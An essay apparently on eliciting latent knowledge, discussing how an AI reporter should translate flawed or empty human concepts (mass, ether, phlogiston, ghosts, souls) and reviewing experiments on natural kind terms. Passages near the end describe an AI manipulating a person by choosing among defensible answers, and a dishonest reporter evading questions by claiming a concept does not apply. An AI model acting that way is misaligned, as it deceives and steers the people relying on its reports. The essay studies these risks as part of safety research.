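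Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that nothing settles whether Newtonians were talking about one or the other. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view, their word "mass" partially referred to both.

A body with a rest mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6 of the speed of light has a relativistic mass of 1 / √(1 − 0.6²) = 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 kg. We can evaluate a Newtonian's sentence about this body by reading "mass" as rest mass throughout, then as relativistic mass throughout, and comparing the results.

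| What the Newtonian says | Rest mass | Relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| This body's mass is more than half a kilogram | True | True | True |
| This body's kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared | False | False | False |
| This body's mass is 1 kg | True | False | Neither |
| Mass stays the same at any speed | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
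| Mass stays the same at any speed, and momentum is mass times velocity | False | False | False |

In units of 1 kg × c², the body's kinetic energy is 0.25. Newton's formula gives 0.18 with the rest mass and 0.225 with the relativistic mass, both of which are wrong. The last sentence in the table is false because no single reading of "mass" makes both halves true, although neither half is false on its own. The mistake in Newton's concept is that it combines the two halves.

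A reporter can answer "yes" when the sentence is true on both readings and "no" when it is false on both. Otherwise, either word would mislead. For the moving body, the reporter should say that there are two quantities, one that stays at 1 kg and another that is now 1.25 kg and gives the momentum when multiplied by velocity. A Newtonian could understand this without learning relativity. Someone designing a shield to stop the body would need the second number, since using the first would underestimate the momentum by a fifth.

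The strict view leads to a strange answer. Suppose the Newtonian weighs the body before launch and gets 1 kg, then measures its momentum in flight, divides by its velocity and gets 1.25 kg. In the Newtonian model, both results measure the same quantity, so at least one must be wrong. A Newtonian who trusts both equally and has no other information will estimate the mass as their average, 1.125 kg. The reasoning is correct given the model, but neither the body's rest mass (1 kg) nor its relativistic mass (1.25 kg) is 1.125 kg.

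Most of the time, this problem doesn't matter. In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, Papineau (1996) argues that scientific definitions are imprecise but that this does not normally make reference indeterminate, and that scientists can refine a definition when it does. With mass, the indeterminacy has no practical effect at ordinary speeds. At 30 metres per second, about motorway speed, the rest mass and relativistic mass of a 1 kg body differ by about five trillionths of a gram.

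One objection to Field is that Newton's word referred to neither quantity. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass have different physical referents, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einstein's can turn into energy. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, replies that a small error changes a word's referent only if there is another candidate close by. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, it contains ten coins, since it can't contain 10.2. Similarly, a word can keep its referent through a change of theory if no other candidate fits better. This is a good reply to Kuhn, but it doesn't solve Field's problem, where two candidates fit about equally well, as ten and eleven coins do for a bag that weighs 52.5 grams.

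Another objection is that "mass" means rest mass. The physicist Strassler describes two usages: in one, a body's mass never changes with its motion, and in the other, E = mc² holds for moving bodies too, so mass grows with speed. Physicists have argued over whether the second quantity should be called mass, and Petkov's *On Relativistic Mass* disputes the translation of a letter by Einstein on the subject. But if physicists now agree to use "mass" for rest mass, that doesn't settle what Newton meant by it.

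There may be more than two candidates. Petkov notes that Einstein's 1905 paper defined two relativistic masses. One of them, the longitudinal mass, is the force needed per unit of acceleration along the direction of motion. For this body it is 1 / 0.8³, or about 1.95 kg. A Newtonian who thinks of mass as resistance to a push from behind is arguably referring to longitudinal mass.

### Did "ether" refer to the electromagnetic field?

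Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light needed a medium, as sound needs air, and they called it the ether. Physicists now explain the same phenomena with the electromagnetic field, which is not made of any material. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981), Laudan used ether theories as examples of successful science whose central terms referred to nothing. He was arguing against the realist view that a theory's success is good evidence that the things it describes exist.

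Hardin and Rosenberg (1982), in *In Defense of Convergent Realism*, replied that realists may let reference follow causal role. On this view, "'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field all along", because the field does much of what physicists thought the ether did.

Laudan (1984), in *Realism without the Real*, objected that this makes reference far too easy. Aristotle explained falling by each body's tendency to move to its natural place, and Descartes by whirlpools of matter. Both ideas explain some of what gravity explains in Newton's theory. But it would be absurd to say that Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction, since their theories did not allow for a force acting at a distance. Thinkers can try to explain the same thing, as these three did with falling, without agreeing about what exists.

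The objection works against a rule that requires only some shared role. It is weaker in the case of the ether, which has more in common with the field than natural place has with gravity. Physicists thought the ether filled space, carried light as waves and held the energy of light on its way from a lamp to the eye, and the field does all of this. Laudan's examples show that there has to be a threshold for how much of the role must be shared, and Hardin and Rosenberg do not say where it is.

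On Psillos's earlier version of the rule, a term refers to something only if that thing fits the term's core causal description, which specifies what the thing must be like to play its role. He thinks the core description of the ether required a structure that carries light waves, but didn't require that structure to be material. Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, points out that the physicists of the time disagreed. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between two bodies must be in some material substance. If Psillos is right, Maxwell was wrong about which of his own beliefs about the ether were essential.

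This matters for ELK because one obvious way to translate a faulty concept, asking people which of their beliefs about it they could give up, can mislead the reporter. Maxwell would have refused to give up his belief that the ether was a material medium, and a reporter that took him at his word would have treated "ether" as referring to nothing. But his refusal would have been a claim about what could physically carry energy, which doesn't settle how he would have used the word if that claim were false. Putnam's question, whether Maxwell would have accepted a corrected description, gets closer to what the reporter needs to know.

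Stanford also describes a proposal by Philip Kitcher, who judges what a word refers to by what the speaker mainly intends on each occasion, rather than giving one verdict for every use. The physicist Augustin-Jean Fresnel referred to electromagnetic waves when he used "light wave" to talk about light, whatever it was made of, but to nothing when he meant a vibration of the ether's molecules. Stanford thinks this doesn't help realists, because the words refer only in uses that don't depend on the theory's distinctive claims. But a reporter doesn't have to defend old theories, and Kitcher's approach seems the best of these for its purposes.

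Suppose a physicist in 1880 asks a reporter whether the ether could carry a signal across the English Channel without a wire. The reporter should answer "yes", because the physicist wants to know about signalling. The physicist then asks how fast the Earth is moving through the ether. The reporter should say that there is no such speed, because the electromagnetic field is not a substance that the Earth could move through. The Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, would be the wrong answer. Even "zero" would be misleading, because it suggests that the Earth drags the ether along.

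On the strict view, the Earth would have a speed through the ether to report. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this motion and found almost no sign of it. Physicists who still believed in the ether could conclude that the Earth drags it along, or that moving instruments shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Someone who never questioned the model would go on choosing between such explanations.

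### When the answer changes what people do

The physicist can make the same plans for a wireless signal whether "ether" refers to the field or to nothing, as long as the reporter makes clear that the signal will arrive. But giving the physicist a number for the Earth's speed through the ether would encourage them to build a better instrument to measure it. The last column of the table shows whether choosing a different answer from the same row could lead a person to act differently.

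| Question | Externalist answer | Strict latent-variable answer | Modest latent-variable answer | Would a person's decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten guests have the flu. Was it miasma? | Yes, if the word refers to the usual cause of such outbreaks; no, if it is empty | Yes, from the illness alone; no, once a search finds nothing rotten | Yes, roughly, but the sick can infect others | Yes: where to send the sick |
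| Someone poisoned ten guests. Was it miasma? | No | Yes, from the illness alone; probably not, once people learn of the poison | No | Yes: whether to look for a culprit |
| The owner bought silicon carbide in good faith. Is it a diamond? | No | Yes | No, if the variable corresponds to the crystal; yes, if it corresponds to the look | Yes for a sale, no for display |
| Is the mass of the body at 0.6 of light speed 1 kg? | Neither yes nor no: one mass is 1 kg, the other 1.25 kg | No: about 1.125 kg, if both measurements count equally | The variable has two counterparts, so give both values | Yes for a shield; at a car's speed, no |
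| Can the ether carry a signal without a wire? | Yes, if the word refers to the field here | Yes | Yes, the field does this work | No, if people learn that the signal will arrive |
| How fast is the Earth moving through the ether? | There is no such speed | Some speed, perhaps one that instruments cannot detect | Nothing corresponds to this speed | Yes: whether to build a better instrument |

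## What is the correct answer when a human concept picks out nothing?

People who spoke of "miasma" and "ether" were describing something real, however badly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks about a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person, or what it should answer when they ask how the ghosts are.

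### Why Wentworth calls it a type error

The person's utility function u takes the ghosts' happiness as an input. In the person's model, this is a variable with values such as "happy" and "restless", but nothing in the world could have either value. Asking whether the person's values are "actually satisfied" means applying u to the world instead of to the model, and the world is the wrong kind of input. Wentworth compares an AI that tries to learn such a function to one that tries to imitate grep, a program that searches text for a pattern, without any text or any way to receive it.

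A programmer might repair the function by adding a third value, "no ghost", and giving it a number. Many readers of the post thought the number was obviously zero. If u adds up one term per ghost, then without ghosts the sum is zero whatever anyone does, so it cannot affect a choice. A family that can afford either incense for its ancestors or medicine for a child should buy the medicine. One critic thought that even an AI that shared the belief would only waste some time and energy, as believers already do. Another proposed that the AI do whatever would please the ghosts if they existed, guided only by the person's beliefs. Demski answered that this suits only someone who would keep believing in ghosts whatever the evidence.

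### When a morality depends on ghosts

In the follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Demski grants that the case looks harmless, then makes it harder in two steps. He first supposes that you and almost everyone you know try to please your ancestors' ghosts, and that this is how you justify honesty, diligence and not murdering your relatives.

Setting the ghost term to zero is no longer harmless. Suppose a lie would give you 1 unit of comfort but, you believe, cause your ancestors' ghosts 5 units of distress. To you the lie is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so you tell the truth. An AI that dropped the ghost term and kept the rest of your utility function would value the lie at 1 and advise you to tell it.

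One could reply that your beliefs already determine how you would react if you learned the truth, and that an AI good enough at inferring values could work this out. So Demski adds a second step, in which you do not trust your own reaction. You would eventually find something to believe and something to do, but you have no confidence now that it would be good. Demski describes three ways it might go:

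- You keep your values and drop the explanation, so lying is still wrong.
- You drop every value that you used to explain by ghosts. You still enjoy physical pleasure, beauty and dancing, if the dancing isn't ceremonial, but you care much less about truth or family.
- You go through your values one by one, keeping those you would have come to hold anyway and dropping those that the belief had warped.

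Even if an AI could predict perfectly which of these you would do, you still would not know which you should do. Demski concludes that you need philosophical help, and calls this the essence of the ontology mismatch problem.

One commenter found the case contrived, because most of a person's motives don't depend on ghosts, even if their explanations do. Someone who stops believing in ghosts still protects their children. Most people would probably keep most of their values too, but an AI can't easily tell which ones. Even among believers in ghosts, a person who is honest for the ancestors' sake may behave the same as one who values honesty for its own sake. Those who light incense for the ancestors may also do it because the neighbours do, or because they like the smell.

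### Four ways to answer

Suppose the person asks a reporter, "Are my ancestors' ghosts happy?" The reporter could answer "no", reply that the question does not apply, answer about the nearest real thing, or give the answer the person would reach after revising their concepts.

"No" follows from Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions. On that theory, "my grandmother's ghost is happy" means that there is such a ghost and that it is happy, so it is false if there isn't one. The strict latent-variable view gives the same answer if the person's model allows for a world without ghosts and the evidence favours that world. But some people's models do not allow for it. Imagine someone who is certain that there are ghosts and thinks they are equally likely to be happy or restless. This person expects the house to creak on one night in ten if the ghosts are happy and on five nights in ten if they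 are restless. Tonight it creaks. The probability that the ghosts are restless is now

0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.25 / 0.3 ≈ 0.83.

No evidence can make this person doubt that there are ghosts, because they give zero probability to there being none, and multiplying zero always gives zero. So the strict answer to whether the ghosts are happy is "probably not", because of some shrinking timber. Even when "no" is right for Russell's reason, it is likely to mislead, because the person will take it to mean that the ghosts are unhappy and make more offerings. If they then ask whether the ghosts are unhappy, Russell's answer is again "no".

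P. F. Strawson objected to Russell in 1950 that if France has no king, calling the king of France wise is not false, because the question of truth does not arise. This supports replying "the question does not apply" when a concept picks out nothing. An externalist can say the same about a word without a referent, and on the modest latent-variable view, a variable with no counterpart has no value to report. In the discussion of his post, Wentworth said that a good translation method should return an error in such cases instead of a wrong answer. Demski would also rather have the AI "gracefully fail" than use the best available translation when none is good.

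But this reply gives the person nothing to act on, and in Demski's harder case it removes the basis of their morality. It also lets a dishonest reporter avoid a question by claiming that a concept does not apply. People would object if a reporter said this about "diamond" with a diamond in plain view, but they would find it harder to object in situations they could not follow, which are the ones ELK is meant for.

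Someone with the modest view could instead accept a loose counterpart and answer about the nearest real thing. An externalist who lets a word refer to whatever causes people to use it could do the same. For ghosts, the reporter could say whether the ancestors died content, whether they would have approved of how their descendants live, or whether the living relatives are at peace. These questions may have different answers, and the original question doesn't specify which one to use. Answering "yes" to any of them also encourages the person to keep spending money on ghosts.

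Demski favours the answer people would reach after revising their concepts. People have often discovered that something they valued did not exist, and they have opinions about good and bad ways of coping with that. Demski wants an AI to learn the ways people would endorse, which may differ from what they actually do. Neither account of meaning requires this. The closest thing is Putnam's test of whether speakers would accept a corrected description, but Putnam used it to find out what a word already refers to. Demski would let people replace the word, which on the strict view changes the subject.

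It is hard to say what counts as the right revision. Demski lists several proposals for improving on people's present judgment. Under one, the right answer is whichever wins an idealised debate between AIs with a human judge. Under another, coherent extrapolated volition, it is what people would think if they were smarter, knew more and had grown up longer together. These methods may disagree, and a small difference between them could determine whether someone still cares about honesty.

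### Dephlogisticated air

In one case from the history of chemistry, no single one of these answers works for every use of a word. Chemists who believed that burning gave off phlogiston thought a fire in a closed jar went out once the air could absorb no more phlogiston. Priestley made a gas by heating a red compound of mercury, and found that candles burned brilliantly in it and that a mouse lived in it for about twice as long as he would have expected in ordinary air. He decided that the gas was air without its phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air". Phlogiston does not exist, so nothing fits that description, but the gas he had made was oxygen.

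In *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978), Kitcher judges each use of Priestley's term "dephlogisticated air" separately. Each use goes back to an event that connects the word to the world. Some uses go back to the description "what remains when phlogiston leaves the air", which fits nothing, so in those uses the term refers to nothing. Others go back to Priestley's encounter with the gas itself, and in those the term refers to oxygen. We tell the two kinds apart by asking what best explains why the speaker said it. When Priestley reported how it felt to breathe dephlogisticated air, for example, he was talking about the gas he had breathed, so the term referred to oxygen.

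The table applies each of the four answers as a fixed rule to three questions a chemist might have asked a reporter in 1780.

| The chemist's question | "No" | "Does not apply" | Nearest real thing | Revised concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a mouse live longer in dephlogisticated air than in ordinary air? | No | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, and the gas is oxygen |
| Is this gas air that has lost its phlogiston? | No | Does not apply | Yes, if losing phlogiston means gaining oxygen | No, the heat drove oxygen out of the mercury compound |
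| How much phlogiston does a pound of charcoal contain? | None | There is no such amount | Minus 2.7 pounds | None, but it takes up about 2.7 pounds of oxygen as it burns |

Kitcher's account supports "yes" to the first question, because the chemist is asking about the gas. Someone who heard "no" or "does not apply" might fail to give the gas to a patient who was struggling to breathe. The other two questions are about phlogiston, and translating it as the nearest real thing gives bad answers. Burning was supposed to release phlogiston but in fact takes up oxygen, so the closest match for an amount of phlogiston is a lack of oxygen, which gives charcoal a negative amount. A reporter that used this translation would be supporting one of the theory's worst ideas, that phlogiston had negative weight, which a few chemists suggested to explain why metals get heavier when they burn.

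The answers under "revised concepts" are the best in all three rows, but they require the chemist to learn about oxygen. Narrow elicitation does not ask the AI to teach new concepts. Without new concepts, the reporter has to work out what the chemist is mainly talking about in each question, and may have to answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

This creates a problem for the approaches in which Christiano and colleagues would train a reporter to give answers that fit together as people expect. A phlogiston chemist would find a reporter that follows Kitcher inconsistent, because it answers both that a mouse lives longer in dephlogisticated air and that the gas in the jar has not lost any phlogiston. To the chemist, gas that has not lost phlogiston is not dephlogisticated air. A consistency check based on the chemist's model would therefore penalise this reporter and favour one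 that gave a coherent account of phlogiston.

### Do animals have souls?

In *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, Jozdien (2024) imagines meeting an eighteenth-century altruist who is wondering whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. One could explain that souls are not really what the altruist cares about and talk about moral patienthood, the property of having interests that matter morally, but Jozdien suspects that the altruist might walk away within thirty seconds. One could instead answer "yes" or "no" according to what the altruist was trying to find out, and translate further or introduce better concepts if the altruist asks more.

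If nothing has a soul, then on Russell's theory "no" is a true answer to whether animals have souls. But the altruist believes that humans have souls, so they will conclude that animals lack something that humans have, and may decide to eat meat. The reporter would have to add that humans do not have souls either, and the altruist might then conclude that it doesn't matter what anyone does to humans. "The question does not apply" is less misleading, but the altruist still has to decide whether to eat meat.

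People in the eighteenth century used the soul to explain feeling, reason, moral responsibility and life after death. A pig can feel but doesn't have all the others, so the capacity to suffer matches only part of the concept. If we still treat that capacity as the nearest real thing to a soul, the answer for cows and pigs is "yes". But the altruist might take "yes" to mean that pigs live on after death, which could make killing them seem less serious.

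It is also unclear where revising the concept would end. A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* thinks that moral patienthood is about as confused a concept as the soul. If we say that suffering is what matters, we have to say what suffering is. We might call it a quale, a felt quality of experience, but then we have to say what qualia are. On this view, the reporter would replace one doubtful concept with another.

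The reporter can give this altruist a better answer than any of the four. Jeremy Bentham thought in the 1780s that the important question about animals was whether they can suffer, so the altruist could have understood that question without modern theory. The reporter can say that pigs feel pain, that they try to avoid it much as people do, and that it knows of no evidence that either pigs or people survive death. These answers bear directly on whether to eat meat, but they help only because the reporter knows why the altruist is asking. If someone asks about souls without giving a reason, the reporter has to guess which facts would matter to them.

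### Can safety do without these questions?

Narrow elicitation leaves out ambiguous questions, so it excludes questions about ghosts and souls by definition. A person could know everything about the world and still not know which of the four answers to give about ghosts. Excluding these questions also fits the way Christiano and colleagues work. They propose a training method and then look for a case in which it clearly produces a wrong answer, and no answer about ghosts would be clearly wrong enough to rule out a method.

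Christiano and colleagues hope that this is enough for safety, but that depends on people leaving the hard questions to their future selves. In their sketch, a person judges only the next 24 hours. The AI considers many possible versions of that person tomorrow, and the person picks the one they would most trust to decide what comes next, for example one who has eaten over one who has missed a meal. That version picks a successor in the same way, and so on. After many steps, someone much wiser judges what should happen in the long run. Their example of a question that people may not yet have the concepts to answer is the moral value of an alien form of life. The question of whether animals matter could wait for the same reason.

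However, the altruist eats every day while waiting, and if animals do matter, each day's delay does harm that cannot be undone later. Christiano and colleagues explicitly assume that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait, and meanwhile do the basics according to current moral views. In the eighteenth century, those views would have included views about souls. An empty concept can therefore still affect decisions even when it is ignored, though this does not show that narrow elicitation would leave humans in danger, which is Christiano and colleagues' main concern.

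An empty concept could also prevent people from ever becoming wiser. Suppose that each day, ordinary experience has a one in a thousand chance of leading a believer in ghosts to give up the belief for good. The chance of still believing after ten years is 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 3 per cent. But someone who thinks abandoning the ancestors is the worst thing a person can do will always prefer that tomorrow's self still believes. If the AI can find such a self every day, the belief lasts forever, and the question never reaches anyone able to revise that belief. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could lead the process astray, and reply that people run the same risk in ordinary life, but there nobody can choose tomorrow's self so precisely.

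Safety depends on concepts such as "conscious" and "happy". If these turned out to be as empty as "soul", it would be unclear what it meant to keep people happy. A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argued that such a discovery is less likely now than in the eighteenth century, because major scientific upheavals have become rarer even though far more people work in science. A critic replied that physicists were just as satisfied in the late nineteenth century, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics, and that a theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists. The critic also said that current physics cannot settle questions about ethics and consciousness. That seems right, and it weakens the argument from scientific progress for the concepts that safety depends on.

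Christiano and colleagues have a partial defence, because they ask how things came about. An AI can report that actors or automata have replaced the people on camera without having a theory of consciousness. But knowing the history does not settle every question. Someone deciding whether to let a machine copy their brain and destroy the original may know exactly what the machine will do and still ask whether they will be conscious afterwards. The cautious advice is to wait, but a dying person may not be able to.

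The most serious problem is manipulation. If several answers about souls are defensible, an AI trying to get the altruist to eat meat can say "no", and one with the opposite aim can say "yes". Neither answer is a clear lie, so a test that looks only for clear lies will miss both. Christiano and colleagues accept that narrow elicitation cannot detect subtle manipulation, and they suggest handling it separately. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Many other advertisements would have seemed just as acceptable beforehand. After watching almost any of those instead, the person would think the paperclips a bad idea, which is evidence that something went wrong.

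The same comparison could work for the altruist. If 90 of 100 equally acceptable ways of answering would lead them to give up meat, and the AI chose one of the other ten, that would be suspicious. But the AI would have to predict how the altruist would react to answers it never gave, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether that is reasonable to ask. It would be simpler to require a reporter to say when it thinks a concept is empty, and what it is answering about instead. An altruist who hears "there are no souls, but pigs can suffer" knows which question the AI has answered, and can ask a different one.

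## Do human concepts themselves point to hidden causes?

So far we have assumed that the owner who bought silicon carbide in good faith has a model of diamonds that includes nothing about what is inside a stone. Much of the disagreement between the strict latent-variable view and externalism came from that assumption. But most buyers probably believe that diamonds scratch glass because of what they are made of, even if they have no idea what that is. If that belief is part of the human model, anyone who applies the model correctly has to consider what is inside the stone.

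### A slot for the hidden cause

Psychologists call this way of thinking psychological essentialism. *Why Essences Are Essential to the Psychology of Concepts* (Ahn, Kalish and colleagues, 2001) describes it as the view that people act as if certain properties both determine what belongs to a category and cause the features one can see. This claim about people could be true even if nothing had an essence. The idea comes from *Psychological essentialism* (Medin and Ortony, 1989), which proposed that part of what people know about a concept is a placeholder that different beliefs can fill. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* (2025), people tend to fill the placeholder with a purpose for hammers, phones and cars, and with a material for gold and coal. They can also leave it empty and assume that some expert knows what belongs there.

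Even small children seem to reason like this. Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman told preschoolers about a kangaroo that goats had adopted, and asked whether it would be good at hopping or at climbing. The children said hopping. They knew nothing about genes, but they expected something about being a kangaroo to matter more than living with goats.

Such a slot is easy to add to a Bayes net. Let N be a stone's inner nature, with arrows from N to its hardness, its glitter and everything else the owner can notice. The owner can't list the possible values of N, but assumes that the stones people normally call diamonds share one value, n*, and counts a stone as a diamond if and only if N = n*. In fact, n* is the carbon lattice. If jewellers had always sold silicon carbide under the name "diamond", n* would have been the structure of silicon carbide, and everything in the owner's head could have been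 the same.

This puts Putnam's same-nature rule into the human model. A defender of the strict view can accept it, because the role of "diamond" in the model now includes its connection to N. When the owner asks about the silicon carbide, the answer is "no" on both the strict view and externalism.

The slot specifies what an AI should look for but not how to translate, since the predictor does not store N or n* under those names. The slot may also have nothing to fill it. For example, people who think of depression as a single hidden condition have a slot for its cause, but nothing fits that slot if the symptoms only cause one another. A slot for inner nature also doesn't cover every externalist example. Burge's arthritis patient was wrong because of how doctors use the word "arthritis", so his model would need another slot for whatever the experts mean by it.

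Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that psychologists could explain their evidence while assuming less about what people believe. People might believe only that being a tiger causes stripes, without any belief about something inside the tiger that causes them. The kangaroo experiment fits this account as well as it fits the hidden-cause account, which Ahn and colleagues defended. If Strevens is right, the human model has no N, and an AI that studied the model would find no reason in it to look for a hidden cause.

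### Earning reference to the outside world

The philosopher June Ku, who has tried to specify formally what an aligned AI would do, connects reference with how people reason about causes. In Ku's view, the simplest systems that have beliefs or desires refer only to their own sensory states. For example, nothing in a thermostat's workings distinguishes the temperature of the room from the reading on its sensor. Moving the thermostat next to a hot lamp changes the outside cause of its state, but doesn't make that state refer to the lamp.

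People do refer to things in the world, but Ku thinks this depends on how they reason. If someone's reasoning follows the rules of causal models, then reading their concept as "the cause of this and that sensation" explains their brain activity and behavior better than reading it as "this sensation." The owner of the vault, for example, sees no point in taping a photograph over the camera lens, which would be hard to explain if the owner's thoughts were only about pictures.

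Wentworth's u′ seems to threaten this argument, since an agent that cared only about patterns of pictures and actions could make all the same choices as one that cared about the diamond. However, Ku counts how the brain works as evidence, as well as behaviour. Ku can therefore distinguish an owner who makes each choice by thinking about where the diamond is from one who looks up pictures and actions in an enormous table, even if they always choose alike.

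Ku calls this approach neo-descriptivist. It separates a term's referent from its intension, roughly a function that gives the term's referent in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pick out the same animals, but they differ in meaning, because in some possible world an animal has one organ and not the other. The function can be in a person's head even though its value depends on the world. As *To what do psychiatric diagnoses refer?* explains, people can know that the drinkable liquid in rivers is water without knowing that it is H₂O, and they can imagine discovering it was something else. Both abilities would be explained if the concept of water had a slot for the hidden cause.

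In the discussion of Ku's talk, a critic agreed with most of this but asked for whom it would be a better explanation. A being that knew the laws of physics and the state of every particle in someone's brain could predict which button the person would press, and the motion of every molecule on the way, without attributing any beliefs or wants to them. Referring to "the cause of this sensation" would not improve its predictions. The critic would want to tell such a being to interpret people by the standards people themselves use for attributing beliefs.

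That is a difficulty for ELK, because a strong predictor might forecast the owner's words in this way. Ku's argument may explain well why "diamond" is about something outside the owner, but an AI could use the argument only after people had told it which kind of explanation they wanted.

### How much H₂O is in water?

Psychologists can test whether people have such slots and how much they rely on them. If hidden structure determined what ordinary speakers call water, they should call a liquid water when they believe it is H₂O and not otherwise. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) tested this prediction in four experiments with 159 undergraduates.

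In the first, students estimated the proportion of H₂O in liquids that people call water and in liquids that people call something else. They put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at 83, so no threshold separated the two groups. They put most of the waters at 89 per cent or less, so they were not reserving the word for the pure substance. They also thought most of the other liquids were mainly H₂O, so they weren't using the word for everything that is mainly H₂O either.

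Students also rated how typical each example of water was. These ratings followed the liquid's importance in human life more closely than its H₂O content. In the last experiment, students judged which sentences about the liquids were acceptable, and Malt concluded that "water" may have both a strict sense, meaning H₂O, and a broader, more common sense that covers mixtures.

Barbara Abbott replied in 1997 that coffee really is water, and that people call it "coffee" because that name tells the listener more. Her reply explains the names well enough, but not why importance to human life predicted which waters seemed typical.

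In *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025) repeated much of this work in Italy with both chemists and laypeople. In the first task, 45 laypeople and 46 chemists each rated one of the two lists of liquids.

| Average estimate of H₂O content | Liquids called water | Other liquids |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 69% | 51% |
| Chemists | 96% | 68% |

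The other liquids actually contained about 76 per cent H₂O on average, and the chemists' estimates followed the true figures more closely than the laypeople's did (a correlation of 0.88 against 0.65). Despite this knowledge, the chemists, like the laypeople, tended to rate a water as more typical the more important it was in human life (correlations of 0.80 for chemists and 0.87 for laypeople). Neither group's ratings correlated significantly with H₂O content, though adding the H₂O estimates slightly increased the share of variation in the chemists' ratings that could be predicted, from 65 to 67 per cent.

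The difference appeared when Mazzuca and colleagues asked directly about composition. Chemists were as willing as laypeople to say that river water, for instance, is a type of water, but more willing to add that such liquids are "only partly water". Their training may not fully explain this, because the chemists were also better educated on average.

All of these liquids contain H₂O, so the results show how people treat mixtures. They count against the idea that "water" simply means H₂O, but they are weaker evidence of what people would call a liquid that looked and tasted like water and contained no H₂O.

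### A liquid that is and is not water

Putnam expected people to say that the Twin Earth liquid is not water. Tobia, Newman and Knobe (2020), in *Water is and is not H2O*, gave 600 people online a story about a substance or animal that resembled gold, water or tigers. In half of the stories it matched the familiar kind in every observable way but had a different chemical structure or ancestry, and in the other half it looked different as well. The 391 people who passed a comprehension check chose among three statements. These are the results when the appearance matched:

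| The lookalike of | It is one | It is not one | In a sense it is, but in a sense it is not truly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tigers | 21% | 37% | 42% |
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |

When the appearance differed too, between 69 and 81 per cent said plainly that it was not one. So appearance mattered a great deal, which it should not have if only hidden structure counted.

The third option may have attracted people who were unsure, so in a second experiment 182 people rated its two halves separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the appearance matched, the average rating was 4.73 for the statement that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the statement that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both are slightly above the midpoint of 4, which Tobia and colleagues acknowledge is only moderate agreement. They also acknowledge that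 people might say something similar about whether a man of five foot eleven is tall, although nobody thinks that "tall" has two senses.

Their stories may also have encouraged the result. Each described scientists who had concluded that the difference was "immaterial for any purpose other than scientific classification", which more or less implies that there are two ways to classify the thing.

That sentence can't explain the results of the third experiment, because everyone in it read the sentence. The researchers told some of the 456 participants that a university had to supply its students with water, gold or tigers for science practicals, and told others that a town required approval for, say, filling a home pool with water. People were more inclined to count the lookalike as the real thing under the town's rule than under the university's. The pattern was the same for genetically modified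 salmon, both among 150 people online and among 193 graduate students, most of them at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. But the context accounted for only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon (2016), in *Ambiguous Reference*, had already argued from experiments that the causal and descriptive theories of reference are both right some of the time. They hold that speakers easily switch between a causal reading of a kind term in one conversation and a descriptive reading in another. On this view, a historian could say that miasma was really a virus and later tell a student that miasma never existed, without contradiction.

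In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Haukioja, Nyquist and Jylkkä found mixed judgments without finding two senses. Across three experiments, people gave weight to both appearance and underlying nature, and their judgments varied in proportion to how similar a new sample was to the standard ones. Haukioja and Jylkkä then tested the two-sense view directly with Jeske Toorman and Giosuè Baggio in *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023). They gave 600 people stories about new samples that looked just like a familiar kind but had a different deep structure, and asked about them using three different sets of questions. The answers did not fit the two-sense view, and were consistent with the idea that only underlying nature counts.

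This is hard to reconcile with the results of Tobia and colleagues. The wording of the questions probably matters, and people who are offered a sentence about two senses may accept a distinction they would never have drawn themselves. The more recent study is a good reason not to treat "water is and is not H₂O" as established. But it doesn't refute the effect of context, which appeared when people rated a single plain statement such as "The liquid from Twin Earth is water".

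### One rule for every concept?

Suppose a reporter gives each object a score

s = wD + (1 − w)A,

where D is how well its hidden structure matches the normal samples, A is how well its appearance matches, and w is the weight on structure. All of these run from 0 to 1. Putnam's rule sets w to 1, and the thin model of a glittering stone sets it to 0. Silicon carbide has D = 0 and, for practical purposes, A = 1, so its score is 1 − w. For a jeweller with w = 0.95 it is hardly a diamond at all, and for a theatre that needs a necklace by Friday, with w = 0.1, it will do.

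The evidence suggests that there is probably no single w for every concept, and for some concepts the formula does not have the right terms. In *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, Hampton and colleagues found that an artefact's current use outweighed both its maker's intention and its appearance. For plants and animals, three things had about equal influence: appearance and behaviour, an inner biological function, and what the offspring were like. *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference* (2012) reports two experiments in which both descriptions and causal history affected what people took a concept to refer to.

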